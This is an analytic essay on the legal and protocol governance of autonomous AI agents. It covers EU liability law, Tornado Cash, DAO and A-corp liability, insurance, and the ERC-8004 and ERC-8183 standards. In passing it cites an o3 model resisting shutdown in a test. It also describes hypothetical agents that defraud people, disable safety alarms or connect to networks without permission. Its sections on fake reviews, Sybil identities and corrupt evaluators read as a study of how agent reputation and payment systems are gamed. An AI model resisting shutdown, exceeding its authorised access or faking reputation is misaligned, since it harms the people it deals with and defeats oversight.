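The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are as troubling as many writers assume, and in 2022 he challenged those writers to say when the gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. If a person can be blamed for deciding to launch an agent, few clear cases remain. Harm can also be dealt with when nobody is to blame. When a storm blows a tree onto a car, an insurer can pay for the car and the council can clear the road. Similarly, if the agent stopped and the people who lost money got it back, the lack of a culprit would matter much less, although some of them would still want to see someone punished.

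Hu and Rong's claim is stronger when the launcher is unknown or dead. Someone is responsible for an agent launched anonymously, but the guests can't easily sue a person they know only by a pseudonym. If Marta has died, they may be able to claim against her estate, but if the agent cheats other guests ten years later, her heirs will probably have spent the money.

The claim that nobody is responsible is strongest when the harm comes from changes that no person made. Spore.fun's software gave each new agent randomly altered settings. The developers chose to allow this, so they share responsibility for the kinds of harm it was likely to cause. But suppose a distant descendant of the original agent switches to a new model, misreads a memory it inherited and falsely accuses a stranger of theft. If the developers had taken every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame. Qu and colleagues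 also expect harm to become harder to trace to a particular person as agents produce offspring and change their own strategies.

Harm for which nobody is responsible is probably rare. A much more common problem could be that someone is responsible but nobody can make them answer for it, which Hu and Rong call an accountability gap.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. Marta would be her agent's provider. She might also be its deployer, but it is unclear whether someone who can no longer control an agent is still using it.

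The strictest duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that schools use to grade pupils or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers must manage the risks, assess before launch whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and include a stop button or a similar way for people to interrupt it. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee it. Where these duties apply, launching an agent that nobody can stop would break the law even if the agent harmed no one.

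This partly answers Hu and Rong's objection that such rules have nobody to apply to when AI is decentralised, because they can apply to somebody before launch, if the authorities can find that person in time. But the stop-button rule wouldn't cover Marta's agent, because renting out holiday flats is not on the high-risk list. Hu and Rong also point out that the Act's exemptions for open-source models are written for identifiable providers and don't account for developers who use pseudonyms. A fine under the Act would not repay the guests. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate rules on compensation for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew them in 2025.

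The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a claim. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The victim must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to claim from the importer instead.

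Suppose Marta's agent also controls the heating and switches off a safety alarm, and a guest suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. That guest could claim compensation from Marta under the Directive, which covers death, injury and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the 300 guests who lost their deposits would have to rely on national laws about fraud or negligence, as would most people who lose money to a cryptocurrency agent.

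The agent's seal looks like a weak defence for Marta. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if it arose from software that the manufacturer still controlled, for example because it could supply updates. Marta might argue that she had no such control because she couldn't update a sealed agent. But the lack of any way to correct the agent existed from the start and may itself be a defect. According to the Directive's preamble, manufacturers who design products that can develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

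The time limit is a bigger obstacle for victims of long-lived agents. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, so a guest poisoned in 2038 by an agent launched in 2027 would be too late to claim. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside commercial activity. That protects the volunteers who wrote the software around Marta's model, but not Marta, who runs a business with it. Member states may, but don't have to, use a public scheme to compensate victims who can't recover anything because nobody is liable or the liable person is insolvent.

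American courts can also hold developers liable for a program's behaviour. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers go ahead after a teenager's suicide.

### Tornado Cash

The best-known attempt to enforce the law against software that nobody controls involves Tornado Cash, which pools many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Some people use it for privacy and others to hide stolen funds. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main smart contracts.

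The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). The Treasury accused the service of laundering money for criminals, including North Korean hackers. The sanctions barred Americans from using it, and the company that issues the stablecoin USDC froze coins held at the sanctioned addresses. Hu and Rong cite a 2025 study by Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, which found that transaction volume fell sharply because intermediaries complied. The contracts kept working for anyone who could still reach them.

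Prosecutors also pursued the developers, and in 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The court rejected the defence that nobody could intervene in the contracts, because Pertsev and his colleagues had chosen to build the service that way. The same reasoning would count against Marta.

Crypto Valley Journal reports that in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the judges held that an immutable smart contract is not property because nobody can own it or keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025.

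That did not end the criminal case against another co-founder, Roman Storm, which concerned his own conduct. The verdict form from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) lists three charges: conspiracy to launder money, conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and conspiracy to violate sanctions. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed business charge and reached no verdict on the other two. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors said that Storm had kept operating the service after the Treasury sanctioned it.

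Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence. At a hearing covered in yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, the defence argued that Storm's work was lawful because the service never took custody of users' money. Prosecutors said that he had profited from money laundering. They wanted to retry him on the two undecided charges in October 2026. But in August the judge moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his request, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

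Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect software developers from criminal prosecution. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance, had warned that upholding Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. That warning seems exaggerated, since prosecutors accuse Storm of running a service and profiting from it, not just of publishing code.

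Hu and Rong argue that the case shows punishment cannot deter, because sending Pertsev to prison had no effect on the contracts. But deterrence is meant to influence people who are deciding whether to launch something similar, not code that is already running. Qu and colleagues argue more convincingly that legal risk may not deter people who launch agents anonymously, for ideological reasons or with malicious intent.

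In some ways Marta would be in a weaker legal position than the developers of Tornado Cash. Criminals used Tornado Cash to move their money, whereas her agent cheats the guests itself, so she can't blame a criminal customer. The ruling on property might not protect her agent either. Even if nobody can own an immutable contract, somebody presumably owns the money in the agent's wallet and certainly owns the machine it runs on. If investigators found that machine, a court could order its owner to turn it off.

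### When a DAO runs the agent

If a DAO rather than Marta had launched the agent, the guests could try to sue the DAO's members. American courts have begun to allow such claims.

The first well-known case involved Ooki DAO, which took over a cryptocurrency trading service in 2021 from the company that had built it. One of the company's founders had told members that the change would help protect the service from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO in 2022. The court let the commission deliver the legal papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. Nobody defended the DAO in court, and in June 2023 the court fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to shut down.

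That judgment was against the DAO as a body. In another 2023 case about the same service, victims of a $55 million theft argued that the token holders were business partners and therefore personally liable for the losses. A federal judge in San Diego found the argument plausible enough for the case to proceed.

In a similar case, an investor sued Lido, a DAO whose service lets people earn a return on their ether, after losing money on its token. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let the investor's claims go ahead on the theory that Lido was a general partnership, with three large investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, among the partners. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because the investor hadn't alleged enough involvement in running the DAO. This ruling and the one in San Diego decided only that the claims were strong enough to continue, and neither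 ordered any member to pay.

In a general partnership, each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. The guests could demand the full $90,000 from the richest member they could find, who would then have to recover a share from the others. This gives victims a good chance of being paid, but it can be harsh. Someone who owned $50 of tokens and once voted on room prices might face the same claim as a founder. This liability also gives members a reason not to vote, even though their votes may be the agent's only oversight.

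A DAO can reduce this risk by registering as a limited liability company, which Wyoming and Tennessee allow. The guests could then usually claim only what the DAO itself owned. Either way, a court order would stop the agent only if the DAO had kept the power to stop it.

### A company run by AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone asking an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been connected to a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

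The law would first have to trace the harm to a human, a link that Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity". They argue that this isn't enough, because the human may have been careful and still unable to predict what the agents would do. They therefore think the law should also be able to punish the agents, for example by taking money the agents need to pursue their goals. That requires "thick identity", a way of deciding which copies and models belong together as one agent.

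It is difficult to decide whether copies of an agent count as one agent or several. If an agent runs as 17 copies with the same goal, fining one achieves little, because the other 16 can carry on and may help it hide its money. If each copy has its own goal, fining all 17 for what one did punishes 16 that did nothing wrong. Models may also differ in how they treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown less when its instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". They think this suggests that some models care about their copies as well as themselves, but the change in wording could have affected the model for other reasons.

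One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court, and the law would require it to disclose its owners. A managing agent would hold the company's private key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. Anything an agent did with the company's credentials would legally be the company's act, so the company could not blame a rogue copy of an agent.

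Courts then wouldn't need to count the agents. The managing agent would have reason to share control only with agents with compatible goals, since any other agent might waste the company's money or get it sued. Companies that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents that respond to fines.

If an A-corp with $15,000 had run Marta's rental scheme, the guests would get $50 each from the company. Marta, as its owner, would have limited liability, so she would normally lose only what she had invested. A court could make her pay the rest if she had given the company too little money to cover its likely debts, mixed its money with her own or used the company to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues would accept greater liability for owners if experience showed it was needed.

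Limited liability also weakens the threat to the company. If its owner regularly withdraws the profits, the company can take $90,000 from guests and have only $15,000 left to lose. A company that kept its money might still profit from fraud. If each fraud earns $1,000 and courts catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10,000 to make fraud unprofitable. With lower penalties, bankruptcy could eliminate the honest companies and leave the dishonest ones, as it did in the example of the 100 agents.

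Hu and Rong think A-corps provide somebody to sue but no way to stop the agent, so the owners could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they can't control. This is a fair criticism of the company structure alone. But Arbel and colleagues would eventually require every agent that takes significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp, and every business that deals with an agent to check that it does. A hosting company that didn't check might have to share the cost of any harm, so an unregistered agent would struggle to rent computers legally.

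An anonymous host could ignore the rule, and so could an agent running on its owner's home computer. Arbel and colleagues also advise against building A-corps on a blockchain, because blockchains are designed to work anonymously and without government. Their proposal therefore suits agents whose owners are willing to be found, which Marta might not be.

### Making the agent a legal person

An A-corp always has a human owner. A more radical idea would make the agent itself a legal person with no owner. A company is a legal person because the law lets it own property, make contracts and be sued. Legal persons don't have to be conscious or have human rights.

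The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU did not create one. Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho banned it in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognising it. These laws may be easier to get round than they look. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software can already control an ordinary company under existing business law. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mainly for crime.

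Qu and colleagues consider a limited form of personhood, under which an agent could be sued, fined and restrained without having human-like rights. Their main worry is that people would use it to avoid liability themselves. Marta could tell the guests to sue the agent, but its wallet might be empty. Mukherjee and Chang report a similar warning from other scholars. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep some liability for people who help to launch an agent or profit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

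They also want courts to be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds. Without that power, the guests would gain nothing by winning a case against a sealed agent. A court could freeze or seize the agent's stablecoins but not its ether. Personhood would let the guests sue the agent, but it would not ensure that the agent had money to pay them or provide a way to shut it down.

### Insurance and deposits

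A more direct way to protect victims is to secure money for compensation before the agent starts. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could make agents carry insurance or post a bond, which is a deposit that pays for any harm they cause. If Marta had to deposit $90,000 in an account that neither she nor the agent could empty, the guests could get all their money back even if she disappeared. A court or an arbitrator would still have to decide which claims were valid, and would need the power to release a deposit held in a smart contract.

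The right size for a deposit is hard to choose. A deposit of $5,000 would give each guest less than $17, while one of $90,000 would keep out people like Ana, whose agent earns $1.50 a lesson.

Insurance spreads the cost of harm. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance per year of causing a $90,000 loss. The insurer can expect to pay $900,000 a year, so it must charge at least $900 per agent. If operators could stop faulty agents after a tenth of the damage, the expected cost would fall to $90 per agent. Insuring an agent that nobody can stop would therefore cost about ten times as much, which would give its builder a financial reason to keep an override.

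These prices are based on the assumption that the agents fail independently. If all 1,000 used the same model and the same malicious message fooled them on the same day, the insurer would owe $90 million after collecting $900,000 in premiums. Insurers also normally refuse to pay for a fraud that their customer planned, but it is not obvious whether they could refuse if the agent had planned it without Marta's knowledge.

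An insurer could require an off switch before offering cover. Cancelling the policy later would not stop a sealed agent, but hosts might refuse to run it if the law required them to check for insurance.

People who launch agents anonymously could ignore all of this. Many countries have the same problem with uninsured drivers and compensate their victims from a fund that insurers pay into, which raises premiums for insured drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could repay the 300 guests even if nobody found Marta. But the owners of insured agents would be paying for her fraud, and the bill would grow as long as her agent kept taking deposits.

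## Can rules built into the network govern agents?

Fines, lawsuits and insurance requirements all work by getting somebody to comply. They fail if nobody can find the person who launched an agent, or if that person, like Marta, can no longer control it. Hu and Rong therefore propose to govern agents through the protocol, so that the network does not carry out certain actions. If a smart contract held every deposit until the guest had arrived, Marta's agent could still advertise flats that don't exist, but it would not be paid for them. Somebody would still have to confirm that the guest had arrived, which is much of the difficulty.

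### Road signs and barriers

The proposal builds on the work of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that behaviour is regulated by law, social norms, markets and architecture. By architecture he meant the way people have built their surroundings. A concrete barrier between lanes, for example, constrains even drivers who don't read or obey road signs. Online, the architecture is code, so a website can reject short passwords instead of penalising users who choose them.

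Hu and Rong claim that code is the only one of the four that can directly constrain decentralised agents. This goes too far, because a court can order a stablecoin issuer to freeze an agent's money. But code has the advantage of working even when nobody can find whoever launched the agent.

Hu and Rong also use the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative rules, which direct an activity that already exists, and constitutive rules, which define it. A speed limit is regulative, since people could drive before there was one and can still break it. The rules of chess are constitutive. If a player moves a rook diagonally, the move doesn't count. Similarly, a blockchain network never makes a payment that has the wrong signature. Hu and Rong want more constitutive rules. A law that requires companies to design for privacy is still regulative, because people can disobey it.

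Their two examples are draft Ethereum standards. They present ERC-8004 as a response to the accountability gap and ERC-8183 as a response to the incapacitation gap.

### ERC-8004: registries for agents

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries to help agents choose whom to deal with. Suppose Ana's tutoring agent needs someone to translate its worksheets. A translation agent would use the registries as follows:

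1. In the identity registry, its owner obtains a numbered token linked to a file that describes the agent's services and how to reach it.
2. In the reputation registry, past clients post scores with labels such as "quality". A client can revoke a review but not erase it, and anyone can attach a reply.
3. In the validation registry, the agent asks an independent checker to examine a piece of work, and the checker records a result from 0 to 100. The checker might repeat the job, verify a mathematical proof that a particular model ran, or verify a statement from an enclave.

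An agent that doesn't register can't build up a record here, so Hu and Rong say the standard defines what it is to be an agent within the system. But an entry leads to a wallet, which may not be traceable to a person. If a registered agent cheated Ana's agent, she would know its number but might still have nobody to sue. Registration makes an agent answerable only if the number is worth something to it, for example because clients trust its record or it has a deposit to lose.

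### ERC-8183: a $100 job

The standard proposed by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, deals with payment. Ana's agent is the client, the translation agent is the provider, and an evaluator decides whether the work is good enough. The evaluator can be a person, another agent, a program or the client itself. The job goes through four stages:

1. **Open.** The client names an evaluator and a deadline, and the two sides agree on $100. The client can still cancel.
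2. **Funded.** The client pays $100 into a smart contract. It can no longer withdraw the money by itself, so the provider can start work without fearing that the client will change its mind.
3. **Submitted.** The provider records a reference to the finished translation, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. **Finished.** If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the provider $100 minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects the work, the client gets $100 back. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund.

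The contract cannot tell a good translation from a bad one, so the result depends on the evaluator:

| Evaluator's decision | Good translation | Bad translation |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | The provider gets its fee | The client loses $100 |
| Rejects | The provider has worked for nothing | The client gets $100 back |
| Does nothing | The provider has worked for nothing | The client gets $100 back |

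The sample contract published with the standard lets an evaluator approve even after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, according to *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026). The outcome can then depend on whether the network processes the approval or the refund claim first.

Hu and Rong contrast this design with Tornado Cash, in which no one could withhold a payment. Under ERC-8183, they write, "no value flows without evaluator attestation". That is true of the provider's fee but not of everything a client might hand over. In an example from Crapis and colleagues, a client hires an agent to exchange one currency for another and, when the job is funded, sends it the money to exchange. If the agent keeps that money and submits nothing, the refund covers only the fee.

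ERC-8183 also doesn't stop an agent from running. A provider whose work the evaluator rejects loses $100 but can look for another client. The standard therefore narrows the incapacitation gap only for agents that depend on payments made through it.

### How much agents use them

Ethereum's website still listed ERC-8183 as a draft in late November 2026. It listed ERC-8004 as a draft in April, though contracts for that standard have been running on Ethereum since January. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first study to cover several networks, counted 173,473 registrations by 13 May on Ethereum and two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base. By October, registered identities had passed 550,000, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

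Most entries in the May count were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, about 12,000 agents in all, had a valid file listing at least one service. Xiong and colleagues also found no validation registry in use on the three networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) likewise describes that part of the standard as not yet meaningfully populated. Clients therefore had to rely on reviews, the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to fake.

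Use of ERC-8183 is harder to measure. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, a developer described one system as the first live deployment their team knew of. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World Chain and BNB Chain have since adopted the standard, but a network's support doesn't show how many agents use it.

### Buying a good name

Suppose a dishonest translation agent wants to take Ana's $100 and deliver gibberish. If a fake review costs $0.05, the agent can buy 50 for $2.50 and still make $97.50.

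The assumed price is realistic. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of posting a review at $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. Fifty reviews would usually be more than enough, because a single perfect score lifted the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The contract stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can avoid this restriction by opening another wallet.

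A rival can destroy an agent's reputation just as cheaply, because the contract accepts scores far outside the 0 to 100 range. The most-reviewed agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 reviews, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

Many reviewers seem to work together. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as part of possible coordinated groups. A shared source of money isn't proof, since two strangers may have withdrawn their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels, which independent customers would be unlikely to do. Removing the flagged reviews left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no reviews.

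There was little to steal at the time, as the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments. That could change if ERC-8183 is widely adopted. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that the standard ties an agent's ability to attract jobs to how much money clients entrust to it, so a false reputation would become more valuable as jobs got bigger.

Earlier drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. A dishonest agent could have authorised its own fake clients, and a later draft acknowledges that requiring authorisation would only partly prevent spam. The contracts now in use don't require it.

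Xiong and colleagues recommend several fixes, but some would raise the cost of cheating only slightly. If clients used the median score instead of the average, an agent with 100 bad reviews would need 101 fake ones, which would cost about $5.60 on Ethereum. Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because a cheat can pay itself from another wallet. A charge that reviewers can't recover would work better. To make 50 fake reviews cost more than the $100 they help to steal, each would have to cost over $2, but hardly anyone would pay that to review a $1.50 maths lesson. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest making the cost rise with a review's influence, for example through a deposit that the reviewer loses if a dispute shows the review is false.

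Even an accurate record can mislead, because an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. A cheat could buy a respected agent's identity along with its history.

Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage from fake reputations instead of detecting them. In their system, AgentValve, agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, measured in money. A payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity connect the payer to the recipient. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a gang, they can have at most $20 at risk with it at any time, even if the gang invents thousands of identities. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, and approving a typical payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. But the network must start with a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and somebody has to choose them.

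### Evaluators who cheat

A provider with no reputation can still steal the $100 if the evaluator helps. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes several ways to arrange this. The provider might bribe the evaluator, or one person might secretly own both. An attacker might also create so many evaluators that clients are likely to pick one of them, or insert a corrupt evaluator into a job by getting a transaction processed first.

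The sample contract gives evaluators another reason to be lenient, because it pays their fee only when they approve the work. With a 5% fee on a $100 job, an evaluator earns $5 for accepting gibberish and nothing for rejecting it.

Developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggest choosing evaluators at random, with more chances for those who put down larger deposits, and taking the deposit from any who judge badly. If a gang held 20% of all deposits, it would control about 20% of decisions. Using three evaluators and following the majority would cut this to about 10%:

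$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

A deposit deters cheating only if someone is likely to catch the cheat. A $500 deposit deters a $100 theft if the chance of losing it is more than one in five. Somebody has to review the evaluator's decision to catch a cheat, but ERC-8183 includes no appeals. BNB Chain's version adds them through an outside service called UMA, according to EtherWorld, but clients then have to trust that service.

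Evaluating some jobs requires no judgement. The tests in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* included programs that evaluated a simple calculation by repeating it on the blockchain and comparing the answers. This method suits work with one correct answer that is easy to check. A translation can be good or bad in many ways, so Ana's agent would need an evaluator who knows both languages.

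### Agents that stay outside

Nothing forces an agent to use either standard. An unregistered agent can still send and receive ordinary payments, and people who get a phishing email don't look up the sender in a registry. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the standards govern only the agents that use them. The fictional inheritance standard has the same weakness.

A network could try to refuse payments from unregistered agents, but a transaction doesn't show whether software or a person signed it. To keep unregistered agents out, the network would have to check every user, including people, and would no longer be permissionless. Checks are more practical in the markets where agents buy what they need. Hu and Rong suggest that an agent might have to present a verifiable identifier before renting a computer. An agent could still pose as a human customer, unless the market checked human customers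 too.

An agent can also escape a network's rules by moving to a laxer one, as Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021. Whether it does depends on what it would lose. If Ana's agent can earn $200 a week on a strict network and $120 on a lax one that fewer parents use, it has a reason to stay as long as the rules cost it less than $80 a week. A phishing agent finds its victims by email and can collect their money on either network, so it loses little by leaving. Such rules therefore have the most effect on agents that depend on a network's customers, and these aren't necessarily the most dangerous agents.

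### Four conditions for fair rules

A rule might still be unfair even if no agent could escape it. Hu and Rong argue that government by protocol is defensible only if it meets the conditions of legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination.

Legitimacy means that some proper authority has approved the rules. An elected body, for example, has usually approved the building code that requires fire exits in a theatre. Nobody elected the people who wrote the two standards. Davide Crapis, the Ethereum Foundation's head of AI, helped write both, and ERC-8183 formalises a design from the agent platform Virtuals. Anyone can comment on the drafts, but few of the people they might affect will ever hear of them. This matters little while agents can ignore the standards, but if large marketplaces began to require them, owners would have to accept the rules or lose their customers. Letting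 a DAO decide the rules would bring back the problems of token voting.

Contestability means that people can challenge and change a rule. In individual cases, ERC-8004 does fairly well, because an agent can reply publicly to an unfair review. ERC-8183 does badly, because a provider can't appeal a wrong rejection. Rules also need correcting because the people who write them make mistakes. The text of ERC-8183 requires the contract to check, just before the client pays, that the price hasn't changed, but the sample contract omits this check. A provider could raise the price at the last moment, and the contract would take the higher amount if the client had authorised it to withdraw that much. Hu and Rong recommend procedures for upgrades and "sunset clauses", under which a rule expires unless people renew it.

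Blockchains have an advantage in transparency because anyone can read the contracts and see the payments. But Hu and Rong want people to understand what the rules do as well as have access to the code. ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose their own scales, and Xiong and colleagues found that some scores labelled "review" were out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be good or terrible. Under ERC-8183, the public can see that an evaluator approved a job, but often can't see the work itself, and the evaluator doesn't have to give a reason.

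The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. The sample contract for ERC-8183 fails this test because its administrator can replace the code that controls everyone's deposits, and can set fees that take a provider's whole payment, even after the work is done. Reviews can also concentrate power. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 reviews.

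The last condition can conflict with contestability, because nobody can repair mistakes in a contract without an administrator. Builders could split the power to change a contract among several people, as with agents. A delay before each change would also give users who object time to finish their jobs and leave.

### Power over the rule-makers

The most serious objection is that power would pass to people the public can't vote out, including protocol designers, the programmers who maintain a network's software and the makers of the chips that contain enclaves. Hu and Rong raise this objection themselves, and admit that such people are often less accountable to the public than the regulators they would replace. They reply that governments can at least find these people, such as the chip makers, whereas they may never identify everyone who launches an agent.

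This reply weakens the contrast between policy and protocol. A parliament that ordered chip makers to stop enclaves from running agents with no off switch would be regulating identifiable companies in the ordinary way. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Hu and Rong's claim that no single point of intervention can govern a decentralised agent, because the chip makers would be such a point for any agent that needs an enclave.

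The reply is more convincing for chip makers than for protocol designers. A chip factory costs billions to replace, whereas anyone can copy a smart contract, delete an inconvenient rule and publish the new version. A court could order Crapis to change ERC-8183, but Crapis couldn't make other developers adopt the change. Many independent parties would have to agree to change the rules of Ethereum itself, as they had to after the theft from The DAO.

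Like stablecoin issuers, rule-makers who are easy to find are also easy for governments to pressure. The countries where the chip makers are based would also be making rules for people elsewhere who have no vote there. These problems don't make the approach worse than having no control, but the rule-makers would need to answer to courts, publish their reasons and have limits on their power, as regulators do.

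### Can blockchains help to restrain AI?

Some people expect blockchain tools to help control ordinary agents too, including those run by large AI companies. In *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, Roberts (2026) describes the Advanced AI Society, a group developing a standard for "proof of control". Agents would have to prove that someone had authorised their actions, and would be unable to falsify their logs. The group's head, Tricia Wang, argues that people can't supervise trillions of transactions by hand, and that outsiders shouldn't have to trust an AI company's account of what its agents are doing.

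The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts the first version of the standard. The group's advisers include the security expert Bruce Schneier, and its members include prominent figures from the blockchain industry, who would benefit if AI companies adopted their technology. Roberts, a finance and cryptocurrency editor, finds the idea promising but doesn't claim to know whether it is the best solution.

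Such proofs would be most useful where whoever receives an agent's request checks them. A bank could refuse an order from an agent that couldn't show who had authorised it. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over could have refused edits in the same way, but its volunteers would have had to install the check and apply it to human editors as well. A reliable log would have helped identify which agents made the edits, but it wouldn't have prevented them.

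IC3, the blockchain research group behind the survey by Allen and colleagues, is more cautious. The survey found relatively little quantitative evidence on whether decentralising AI improves results that matter to people, such as what providers and users pay. Ari Juels, one of its editors, calls cryptocurrency a "hard" technology, with strict rules and definite results, and AI a "soft" one that nobody fully understands. He said combining them carelessly can be "like soldering Jell-O", but he thinks a good combination could make AI systems more secure and reliable.

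A spending limit is one such combination. An ERC-8183 job with a language model as its evaluator is riskier, because a soft judgement determines where the money goes.

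## Could registries, votes and constitutions govern agents?

A smart contract can withhold a payment, but it can't investigate fraud, consider a neighbour's complaint or detect that one of its rules has become unfair. Human societies leave such work to regulators, courts and parliaments. Four proposals would build similar institutions for AI agents, though so far people have debated them much more than they have tried them.

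### ETHOS

Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, proposed the Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System, or ETHOS. Every agent would have an entry in one global register on a blockchain and belong to one of four risk classes:

| Class | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare, mass surveillance | A ban |
| High | Medical diagnosis, financial management | Audits, constant monitoring and compulsory insurance |
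| Moderate | Teaching, customer service | Disclosure to users, privacy and bias checks, and compulsory insurance |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, recreation | The owner certifies the agent |

An agent's class could change with new data about its behaviour. A DAO would set the thresholds and approve high-risk agents. Its members would include developers, regulators, auditors, civil society groups and users, and experts would have more votes on subjects they know. This avoids simple rule by the largest token holders, but somebody has to decide who counts as an expert.

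Suppose Omar runs an agent that trades shares for 200 clients. Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, sketches how penalties might work for such an agent. Together with ETHOS, the sketch gives this sequence:

1. Omar registers the agent, which gets a digital identity that records its risk class and audit results. Because it manages money, it is in the high-risk class and Omar has to insure it.
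2. An auditor confirms that the agent follows market rules and issues a "soulbound" token, a certificate that the agent can't sell or give away.
3. To receive live prices from a stock exchange, the agent puts its compliance tokens at risk as a deposit. Say they are worth $10,000.
4. Services called oracles copy the agent's trading records onto the blockchain. Validators check the records, and lose deposits of their own if they approve false ones.
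5. The agent starts placing large orders and cancelling them at the last moment, which misleads other traders about demand. A smart contract takes part of its deposit. Repeat offences cost it access to the prices for a time, and a major offence costs it the certificate until it undergoes retraining.
6. Omar objects that the agent had good reasons to cancel. A panel of human validators reviews the case and can overrule the penalty.

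The fifth step is the weakest. An oracle can report that the agent cancelled 900 of 1,000 orders but not why, and honest traders cancel orders too. Losing the certificate matters only if exchanges require it. And if Omar had sealed the agent in an enclave, nobody could retrain it.

The risk classes are also a poor fit for agents with wallets. Personal assistants are in the minimal class, where insurance is optional. Yet Chaffer and colleagues use a personal assistant that makes a large payment by mistake as their example of why consumers might want insurance.

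They acknowledge that nobody has tested ETHOS, and suggest a pilot in an industry such as finance. Chaffer calls the 2025 sketch "purely theoretical".

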